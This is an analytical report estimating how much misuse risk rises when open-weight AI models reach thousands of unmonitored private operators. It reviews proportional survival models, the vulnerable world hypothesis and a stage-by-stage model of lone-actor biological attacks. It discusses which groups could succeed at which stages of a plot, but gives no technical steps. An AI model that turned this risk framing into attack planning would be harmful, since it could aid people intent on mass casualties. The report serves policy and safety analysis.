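# Estimating misuse risk when capable AI spreads to thousands of private operators

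## Who could misuse a model that anyone can run

Researchers who work on AI misuse study how much capable models help people who intend serious harm, such as a biological or chemical attack or a destructive break-in to computer systems. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, starts by observing that leading developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI now treat such an attack as a credible concern. Its likelihood remains in dispute, partly over how many people could misuse these models. A few companies run the strongest models on their own machines, where they can watch for abuse. But models not far behind the best are now free to download, and whoever downloads one can run it unobserved. How much does the risk of a serious attack rise if a capable model spreads from a few monitored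 services to thousands of private operators?

One simple assumption is that misuse risk grows in proportion to the number of people with access. Whether this is true depends as much on the people as on the software, including how many want to do harm, how many of those try, and where their attempts fail.

### Hosted models, open weights and private operators

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and software that uses them to produce text or carry out tasks. A hosted model stays on a provider's computers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the provider can monitor the traffic and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The standard definition of "open source" also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of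 Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are all that a person needs to run the model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several good reasons to publish weights. Some safety research needs them, and users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. That permanence also means that a developer who regrets a release cannot take it back.

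A private operator is a person or organisation that runs a model on hardware it controls, so that no outside provider sees the use or can stop it. The operator might be a hobbyist with a good graphics card, a hospital that will not send patient records to an outside company, or a university that opens its model to every student. In the university's case, the operator and the users are different, and one operator may have tens of thousands of users. The university can log their use, but nobody requires it to read the logs.

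Nobody knows how many private operators exist. The best partial count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a scan of the internet by two security firms for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The scan picked up 36% of them only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The full number must be larger, because the count misses everyone who kept the program's default setting, which accepts requests only from the machine itself. Because the machines found were open to the internet, the person using one may not be its owner.

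So 10,000 private operators, the running example from here on, is a modest figure if any model counts, but a more demanding assumption if the model has to be a leading one. The most common size of model on the scanned machines was 8 to 14 billion parameters. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion, at least 200 times as many. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Its first operators will mostly be organisations and people who rent servers. (Rented servers are a borderline case, since the cloud company can still switch the machine off.) Home users will get similar ability later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of leading models within a year or less.

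### How far open-weight models trail

In the most recent measurement, open-weight models were three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

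The lag between closed and open models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it has been growing since. An average is therefore more useful than the lag on any one date. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months on its own index, and Mozilla got about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

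Other measurements give a wider gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model for computer security work matched the scores closed models had reached at least six months earlier. AISI's tests in mid-2026 gave a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material close to the public questions. If so, the secret tests are the better guide, and the headline figure of three months somewhat understates the gap.

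None of these numbers measures the gap in usefulness to an attacker. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and a general index averages across skills unrelated to violence. Closed developers may also hold stronger models than they have released, as Raschka points out. The figures do suggest that an ability a monitored service offers today will probably be available on unmonitored hardware in roughly three to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert assessment, had already put the lag at under a year in its November update. Users would not always notice the difference in quality, either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two of that summer's open models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been paying closed providers for.

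### The stages of a plot

Most research on private misuse concerns the lone actor, a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. Definitions vary between studies. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, includes cells of up to five people if no terrorist organisation or state directs them. This definition covers Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Omar Mateen, who shared Islamic State's ideology but had no formal links to it. It excludes the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five members working on its weapons.

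Someone plotting an attack generally forms the intent to do harm, chooses a target, plans the attack, obtains materials, produces whatever the attack requires, and delivers it. They must stay undetected throughout. How much work each stage takes depends on the kind of attack. Someone who drives a vehicle into a crowd has nothing to produce, and a computer intrusion needs hardly any physical materials. For a biological attack, production takes months of skilled laboratory work, and every month is another chance for somebody to notice. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly.

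Four more terms describe what can happen along the way.

- A *bottleneck* is the stage at which most attempts fail. If nearly everyone fails at production, a model that writes excellent plans changes little.
- *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from AI, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have used.
- *Leakage* is an attacker's disclosure, deliberate or not, of the intention to do harm before the attack. It may be a boast to a friend or a post online.
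- A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined time. The base rate that matters most here is the *attempt rate*, the number of people per million who seriously try a given kind of attack in a year.

The bottleneck may be several stages rather than one. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed rejected the idea that one hard step blocks every biological plot, and preferred to think of several imperfect barriers in sequence. On that view, removing one barrier raises the risk only a little if the rest are strong, but removing two can raise it by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

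Uplift depends on what a model is compared with. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and computer security. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this copy fell short of the company's closed model o3, and that it might add marginally to what other open models could already do in biology. The uplift was therefore small compared with other open models at the time, but it could have been much larger compared with a search engine. A long series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, can also add up to a large change.

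### Access, ability, intent and attempts

People arguing about open models often confuse four groups: those who have access to a model, those who could succeed in an attack with its help, those who want to do harm, and those who try. The groups overlap, but none is a fixed share of another. Many people who could carry out a successful attack don't want to, and some people try with no chance of success.

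Righetti's estimates for one narrow danger, a lone actor's biological attack that starts an epidemic, suggest how few of the people able to do harm would try. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could mount such an attack without advanced AI, with a plausible range from 23,000 to 405,000. If future AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the figure would be about 981,000. The estimated share of able people who would try in a given year is 0.3 per million among those with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million among other science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million among everyone else. The estimates don't include a separate figure for people who want to do harm but never act on it, because nobody can count them.

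With that level of AI help, the number of able people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly able people come from the groups with lower attempt rates. The gap would be wider if Righetti had not also doubled those groups' attempt rates. It is reasonable to assume that attempts rise somewhat with ability, since the usual explanation for the rarity of such attacks is that they are hard and people therefore seldom attempt them.

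Suppose that the 10,000 private operators are all science graduates, that they are no more violent than other graduates, and that their model gives the full help that Righetti imagines. About 1,100 of them could do the laboratory work. At 0.06 attempts per year for every million people able to do that work, the whole group would produce one attempt in roughly 15,000 years. If each operator shared the model with 1,000 similar people, the interval would shrink to about 15 years. The two cases differ only in the number of people using the model through each operator, and nobody knows that number.

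Both figures assume that operators are an ordinary sample of graduates. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because people with something to hide have a particular reason to want a model that no one monitors. The calculation also leaves out cruder attacks, which far more people are able to carry out. Most private operators could use a hosted model before they downloaded an open one, so their move to private hardware doesn't increase the number of people with access, but it does change what they can do unseen.

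### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of research covers all of this. Theory identifies which quantities to estimate. For example, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. Separating these quantities keeps an argument about one from being mistaken for an argument about another, but it doesn't provide estimates of them.

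The record of past attackers is the natural starting point for numerical estimates. It provides base rates, the frequency of leakage, the points at which plots failed and some sense of attackers' habits. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have tended to favour cheap, reliable and adaptable technology over anything sophisticated, and that many of the AI threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. But nearly all of the record predates capable AI, and it omits plots that were quietly dropped. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts can assign probabilities to more than past events.

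Researchers measure uplift directly in controlled trials by giving some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing the results. No other source of evidence can separate the effect of AI from the talent of the person using it. But the participants are volunteers who don't intend to hurt anyone, and a trial usually covers only one stage of a plot. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that uplift in biology is also hard to quantify because data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge plays a role.

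Observed use, meaning what providers and police have caught people doing with AI, involves real offenders, but most of the evidence comes from hosted services, and there is least of it for private operators. IISD, a policy institute, says in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace and to prevent. The absence of known cases on private hardware is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

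The remaining method is forecasting, in which experts or practised forecasters combine all the other evidence into a probability. Forecasts can address the future, which records cannot, and they make disagreement visible. But they are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic attack without advanced AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Experience narrows such ranges slowly, because a decade without an attack is likely whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%.

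## Models that multiply people by probability

The simplest way to estimate misuse risk is with a proportional model, which multiplies the number of people with access to powerful AI by a fixed probability that any one of them will use it to cause a disaster in a given year. Many warnings about the spread of AI rely on the same idea, usually without numbers. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists wide access to powerful AI, including access by terrorists and rogue states, among the factors that make catastrophe more likely. This arithmetic first appeared in writing about extraterrestrial life.

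### From the Fermi paradox to an equation

The universe is old and large enough that we might expect other civilisations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) proposes that they destroy themselves. It argues that any species that can build rockets also has computers, and will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry. In this account, a single individual with the will to do it then uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

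*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), by John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, generalises this into a model with two parameters. E is the number of entities (people or organisations acting separately) that each have the means to end civilisation. P is the probability that a given entity does so in a given year. The model gives a survival time for any choice of E and P, whereas Cooper's argument has the same ending for every species.

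The derivation is short. Someone who has probability P of causing the catastrophe this year has probability 1 − P of not causing it. If E such people act independently, the chance that none of them causes it this year is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years, the chance that civilisation survives is therefore

(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the value of y at which this chance equals one half. Taking logarithms gives

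y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and ln 0.5 is about −0.7. The median is therefore about 0.7/(E × P) years. Doubling either the number of capable people or P halves the median.

If 10,000 private operators each had the means to cause a catastrophe and P were one in a million, E × P would be 0.01 and the median time to catastrophe would be about 69 years. The chance of catastrophe would still be 1% in the first year and about 9.5% over the first decade.

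Half of all civilisations with the same E and P would be gone after one median lifetime, and half of the remainder after the next. After 80 such periods, about one in 10^24 would be left. The 2019 paper offers this as a possible answer to Fermi's question of why we see no sign of other civilisations. But that absence is poor evidence for the model. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain it, since even 99% of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to resolve the puzzle. Once the calculation properly accounts for scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the observable universe. In that case there is nothing for self-destruction to explain, and the model has to be judged on what is known about people on Earth.

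### Who counts as capable

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, estimated E by counting authors in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. About 180,000 people had written five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. This publication threshold was a stand-in for "sophisticated knowledge" of the field, a term with no agreed definition. With P at one in a million, the median survival time is 3.8 years.

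Sotos then considered the objection that a plot on this scale would need staff and equipment as well as knowledge. On that view, the capable entities are the very rich, and their number depends on how much the project would cost. The table applies the same P to each count. It also includes the 10,000 operators, on the unrealistic assumption that all of them are fully capable.

| Who is in E | E | Chance of catastrophe per year | Median survival time |
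| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 0.002% | about 29,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 0.02% | about 3,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 0.28% | 251 years |
| Private operators, if all were capable | 10,000 | 1% | 69 years |
| Authors on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 16.5% | 3.8 years |

The longest median is more than 7,000 times the shortest, and the two differ only in the guess about what a catastrophe requires. Sotos calls this part of the argument speculative. The author count is also hard to reconcile with the model's definition of E, which includes a molecular biologist only if that person knows how to collapse civilisation. Five papers show that an author is competent in some part of the work, but not that they could do all of it.

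P is also an assumption, although Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low. As a rough comparison, Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, with about 89,000 people able to start one. With P at one in a million, the same number of people would give a yearly chance of 8.5%, more than fifty times as high, and for a far worse event. A later section covers measured attempt rates.

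The record since 2015 also counts somewhat against the most pessimistic row. If 180,000 people had been capable throughout that period, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of surviving to the end of 2026. That chance isn't low enough to refute the figures, and the calculation could only be done if civilisation had survived. Still, it is a reason to doubt that E and P were both so high.

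In the 2021 paper, Sotos mainly argued that a superintelligent machine, one far better than humans at nearly everything, would add little to the danger. One more capable entity shortens the median by 28 days if the world has 3,000 capable biologists, and by less than seven hours if it has 30,000. Sotos was more concerned about "savant" software, which greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few areas. It could give many more people the ability to do harm, which would raise E in the model.

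### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry without an equation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

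Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could not have got rid of all glass and metal, and sooner or later many cities would have been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most strongly condemned acts, no world body can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or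 world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

That range of motives includes the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. They might act from ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom argues that for almost any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it. Few people in the residual can do much damage today, but some would be able to destroy civilisation if that became easy enough.

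How easy a weapon must be to build before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm one use can do. A weapon that destroys part of one city might not threaten civilisation, even if five semi-skilled people could build it in a year. A biological weapon that took the same effort could, because a single release might kill billions.

Bostrom quantifies very little of this. He leaves the truth of the hypothesis open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no date for a black ball and no probability of finding one. He says only that the residual is plausibly more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. That is a share of the population, whereas the P in Sotos's model is a yearly chance, so one can't be substituted for the other. If one person in a million is set on destruction and everyone else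 never would be, a fixed group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a person, and the danger stays at that level however much time passes. If each member instead has a yearly chance of one in a million, the danger reaches 50% after 69 years.

The two approaches also differ on how much prevention can achieve. In the two-parameter model, halving P halves a small yearly risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a given black ball would require. The number might be one or hundreds, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it saves civilisation only if the number required falls within that narrow range. Reducing the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000, for example,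 makes no difference if one person is enough.

Such a technology may not exist. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even with weak policing and governance, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen takes both views seriously and warns against relying on intuition to choose between them. For example, Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was wrongly sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

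An online essay, *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, compares freely released language models to the easy bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. In that experiment, everyone already has the glass and the battery, so only a lack of knowledge protects the world. A downloaded model can supply knowledge, but its user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The comparison would hold only if lack of knowledge were the only obstacle.

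### What the multiplication assumes

The step from one person to E people assumes that they act independently. But people who consider violence read the same news and copy each other, and Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give many more people the idea. Suppose that P is zero in nine years out of ten and ten in a million in the tenth, which leaves the average unchanged. For 10,000 capable people, the median time to a first catastrophe rises only from 69 years to 72. For 180,000, it roughly doubles, from under four years to eight, because the extra attackers in a bad year add little once one has succeeded. For a given average P, imitation therefore makes a first catastrophe slightly less likely than the formula implies. If civilisation survives the first attack, imitation also makes others likely to follow.

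Giving everyone the same P is less of a problem than it looks, because Sotos shows that a person with three times the normal P can count as three people, as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1. The risk depends on the sum of everyone's individual probabilities, and one person can dominate that sum. If one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the median time to a catastrophe would fall from 251 years to 4.2, and that person would account for about 98% of the risk.

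Differences between operators weaken the case for scaling risk with access. Ten thousand ordinary operators, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misuse, add as much risk as a single operator with a 1% chance. Download counts don't show how likely each operator is to misuse the model. Total risk may barely change if a model spreads first to hobbyists and hospitals, but it may jump if a few people already planning an attack start using it, even though the number of operators hardly changes.

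The model defines P as the chance that a given person ends civilisation in a given year, so it already includes every way in which a plot might fail. Using a guess about how many people want to do harm as P would assume that every attempt succeeds. To take two invented rates, if one capable person in a million tried each year and one attempt in a hundred worked, P would be one in a hundred million. The median time until civilisation ends would then be about 6,900 years for 10,000 people. The model also leaves out partial success, since in any year civilisation either survives or ends.

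The last simplification is that E and P never change. If E starts at 10,000 and doubles every five years while P stays at one in a million, the median falls from 69 years to 17. If E instead stays at 10,000 and better defences cut P by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time is about 9.5%. There is then no median, because the chance of catastrophe never reaches one half.

Sotos expects something closer to the first case, because microbes can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure, defenders have to be ready for every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one, and living things are easier to break than to repair. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that the spread of AI capabilities may also reduce risk by strengthening defences against misuse. It stresses the time between a leading developer telling governments about a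 dangerous capability and malicious people obtaining it, because protective measures have to be in place before that period ends. A model with a constant P cannot account for the effect of such preparation.

### Access is not capability

The most serious misuse of the model is to count everyone with access to AI in E. With 100 million users and P at one in a million, the median survival time would be two and a half days. This absurd result comes from the choice of E, because Sotos counts only people who have every capability the catastrophe requires, and a chatbot account or a downloaded file doesn't by itself give anyone all of those capabilities.

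A fairer calculation counts the people AI adds to E. In the earlier example built on Righetti's estimates, about 1,100 of the 10,000 operators could do the laboratory work for a biological attack with full AI help. Even if a catastrophe required only the laboratory work, E would be 1,100 and the median about 630 years. Some of the 1,100 would have had the skill without AI, so giving them a private model wouldn't change E, but it could raise P if working unobserved made them more willing to try or less likely to be caught.

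So the number of operators is a poor substitute for E, and doubling the number of operators need not double the risk. The risk could rise by much less if the new operators lack other essentials, or by much more if the model improves at the same time and supplies the last thing that many existing users were missing.

### Why a tiny probability can still matter

The multiplication is still useful because it shows that the rarity of murderous people is little comfort when a single success would do enormous harm. With the lower P from the example above, one in a hundred million, and 10,000 people who really are capable, the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. If it killed 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, the average loss would be 120,000 lives a year. Most governments would spend a good deal to prevent that, even though a catastrophe is unlikely in any given century.

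Sotos concludes that even one capable and zealous person, acting alone, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He recommends reducing both the number of people who can cause one and the probability that any of them will want to. Bostrom thinks limiting the number has the best chance of working early on, while a dangerous technology is still hard to use and needs special equipment, a period that could last several years. The capable people may all work in one kind of laboratory at that stage, and closer screening of applicants could keep a dangerous person out. Screening loses most of its value once an average person can do the same thing at home.

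The defence of these models is much weaker for attacks whose damage stays local. Ten thousand capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, would produce an average of one attack a century. That is no threat to civilisation if it falls only when hundreds of people each destroy a city.

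## Models that follow a plot stage by stage

A stage model replaces the single P of a proportional model with the product of separate estimates for each stage of a plot. Righetti's study does this for one kind of attack, in which a lone actor makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

### Six factors and the evidence for them

The model is a single product:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

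| Factor | What it measures | Righetti's grade for the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, actors | People who have the relevant education and could pay for the equipment | High |
| L, laboratory success | Chance that such a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no interference from the police | Low |
| O, operational success | Chance that someone who can do the laboratory work would also manage the rest, such as obtaining materials, staying undetected and delivery | Medium |
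| R, attempt rate | Share of capable people who put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year | Low |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Low |
| D, deaths | Number of deaths if it does | High |

The first four factors differ between three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of capable people in a group. Multiplying that by R gives the number of attempts they make per year, and E converts attempts into epidemics. These numbers are so small that they are nearly equal to yearly probabilities.

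The count of actors is the best supported. Righetti started from American degree statistics, allowed for older graduates whose skills have faded, left out people who could not afford a laboratory, and scaled the result up to cover the whole world. This gave about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million other science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others.

Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a laboratory biologist would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. One published assessment put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people, but the median answers to a survey implied only about 11% for people with doctorates. Righetti chose 20% for those with doctorates, 1% for other graduates and 0.1% for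 everyone else.

No direct data exist on operational success, so Righetti used comparisons, some of them remote. Two of 32 recorded plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target. He treats this 6% as a lower bound because presidents are so heavily protected. In a sample of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, and he treats this 78% as an upper bound. He estimates the chance of success at about two-thirds for people with doctorates, who can more easily explain what they are doing, and 26% for the other two groups.

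The attempt rates are those given earlier (0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million), each with a range spanning a factor of 100. A later section examines the evidence for them. The escalation figure multiplies three estimated probabilities: that a suitable virus is already known (40%), that the attacker picks it (50%), and that it then spreads despite countermeasures (80%). This gives 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. The estimate of 2.5 million deaths comes from the record of natural pandemics. A "high" grade seems generous here, since no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic.

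### What the AI would have to do

Righetti's main scenario assumes that a future AI system passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial with 100 science graduates. One group uses the best AI available, with its refusals switched off, and the other has only the internet and AI from 2023. Everyone has three months in a real laboratory to complete a demanding virology task. The AI passes if it raises the share who succeed by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%.

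In the second test, graduates have two weeks to write an attack plan using the AI. Judges appointed by the American national security community mark the plans, and the AI passes if the average score is seven out of nine. In a 2023 study, teams of three people with only the internet scored 3.5.

Of the changes Righetti then makes to the model, only the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% comes directly from these tests. He uses his judgement to double the figure for people with doctorates to 40%, raise everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%, and double the attempt rates of the two less expert groups. Even going from the trial to the 11% is a large step, because the volunteers would have a laboratory, a budget and a cash reward for success, while an attacker may give up long before three months have passed.

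### Which group accounts for the risk

Righetti doesn't publish the split between groups after AI help, but the central value of each factor gives a good approximation.

| Group | Capable people without AI help | Yearly chance that one of them tries | Capable people with AI help | Yearly chance that one of them tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 20,000 | 0.60% | 40,000 | 1.21% |
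| Other science and engineering graduates | 52,000 | 0.16% | 572,000 | 3.43% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 0.05% | 520,000 | 1.04% |
| Total | 124,000 | 0.81% | 1.13 million | 5.68% |

One attempt in five escalates, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI help and 1.1% with it, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%.

Without AI help, people with doctorates are a sixth of the capable people but account for three-quarters of the risk. AI help doubles the number of capable people with doctorates and increases the number in the other two groups ten- or elevenfold. Other science and engineering graduates then account for 60% of the risk, and people with doctorates for about a fifth.

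The newcomers lower the pool's average attempt rate by almost a quarter. So although the pool grows ninefold in this calculation (elevenfold in the published figures), the risk rises only sevenfold. If two of the attempt rates had not doubled, the risk would have risen about fourfold.

Risk can grow even when the pool stays the same size. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The pool stays at 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 1.05% to 1.3%, and deaths per year rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

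In the model, the added risk also depends heavily on who the private operators are. If the AI gave each of them the help assumed here, 10,000 laboratory biologists would add about 25 times as much risk as 10,000 other science graduates, and about 800 times as much as 10,000 people from the remaining group. But if everyone had access, about two-thirds of the added risk would come from the other science graduates, because there are so many of them.

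### Why the totals don't multiply out

Righetti's headline figures come from a simulation of 100,000 runs. In each run, a computer draws a value for every factor from that factor's range and multiplies the values together. The headline figure is the median result, and 90% of the results fall within the interval in brackets.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
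| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The yearly chance with AI help and the yearly chance without it depend on many of the same unknowns, such as how often people try and how often a release escalates. If the true risk without AI help is near the top of its range, the risk with AI help is probably near the top of its range too. So although the two intervals overlap, this doesn't mean that AI help might make no difference.

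Multiplying the central values gave 124,000 capable people above, compared with 89,000 in the simulation. Similarly, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000. The totals differ mainly because the ranges are lopsided. A few of the possible epidemics are enormous, and they raise the average to about 2.5 million deaths, although the median is nearer one million. The published 2,000 is a median, so multiplying a probability by the average number of deaths gives a higher figure.

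Adding the groups' middle values doesn't give the middle value of the total either. Righetti's middle values for the yearly chance of an attempt are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which sum to 0.5%, yet the simulated total is 1%. For example, suppose each of three groups independently has a 60% chance of contributing 1 unit of risk and a 40% chance of contributing 100. The middle value for each group is 1, so the three sum to 3. But there is a 78% chance that at least one group contributes 100, and the middle value of the total is 102.

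A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the average loss rather than the middle value, because the average accounts for rare but enormous epidemics. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that Righetti uses for many of his factors, the average without AI help is about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the headline figure.

### An odd row in the summary table

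Righetti's summary table mislabels its figures for operational success, which are 67% for people with doctorates and 33% for the other groups. The table describes them as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but they are success rates. In the detailed tables, Righetti starts with 33,000 people with doctorates who could do the laboratory work, applies a success rate of 65%, and arrives at 22,000 capable people. The label would also mean that experts get caught twice as often as novices, which contradicts Righetti's explanation that experts have better cover stories.

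Taking the label literally gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.17%, almost the same as before, so a reader who checked only the total would miss the mistake. But the share of the risk from people with doctorates would fall from about 70% to just over a third, which would direct prevention efforts at the wrong people.

The value for the two less expert groups is also inconsistent. It is 33% in the summary and 26% in the detailed tables, but is adjusted upward to 50% in the text. These differences are small compared with the width of the intervals.

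AI help leaves this factor unchanged, which is more surprising because the scenario's AI is good at planning attacks. Righetti explains in a footnote that two effects roughly cancel. A graduate who can make a virus without AI is exceptional, and probably better than most at the rest of the plot too. AI lets less exceptional people do the laboratory work. They would be worse at the rest of the plot on their own, but the AI helps them with that as well.

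This is plausible, but nothing shows that the two effects are the same size. If AI help raised operational success to 50% for the two less expert groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 2% instead of 1.1%. The effects are also less likely to cancel out for people with doctorates. Their laboratory success only doubles, so those who become capable with AI help should not be much more ordinary than those who already were.

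### When the factors move together

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. The difficulty is estimating each later probability for the people who passed the earlier stages, rather than for everyone. Suppose that 1% of people are highly able and have an 80% chance of passing each of two stages, while everyone else has a 1% chance at each. About 1.8% of people would pass any one stage. Multiplying 1.8% by itself gives 0.03% as the share who pass both, but the correct figure is about 0.65%, twenty times as high, because almost everyone who passes both stages is highly able.

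Righetti allows for this by using judgement to raise the operational success rate, and leaves out a formal measure of correlation to keep the model simple. The size of the increase is debatable. One reviewer of the study objected that a person who handles the science well may be terrible at keeping a plot secret. If success in the laboratory is mostly luck, it is weak evidence about the rest of the plot, and the rate needs hardly any adjustment.

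Multiplying stage probabilities can also give too low a result when an attacker has several ways to get through one stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Anterola and colleagues argue that both obtaining materials and delivery are stages of this kind, so a model that includes only one route through them understates the risk.

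A bottleneck, by contrast, limits how much AI can add. If a plot has a 50% chance of success at planning and a 1% chance at production, flawless planning can only double its overall chance, from 0.5% to 1%. Anterola and colleagues find this only temporarily reassuring, because they expect laboratory automation and AI design tools to weaken the practical barriers too. The companion models for cyber attacks treat each step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that this misses cases in which a partial failure makes a later step harder.

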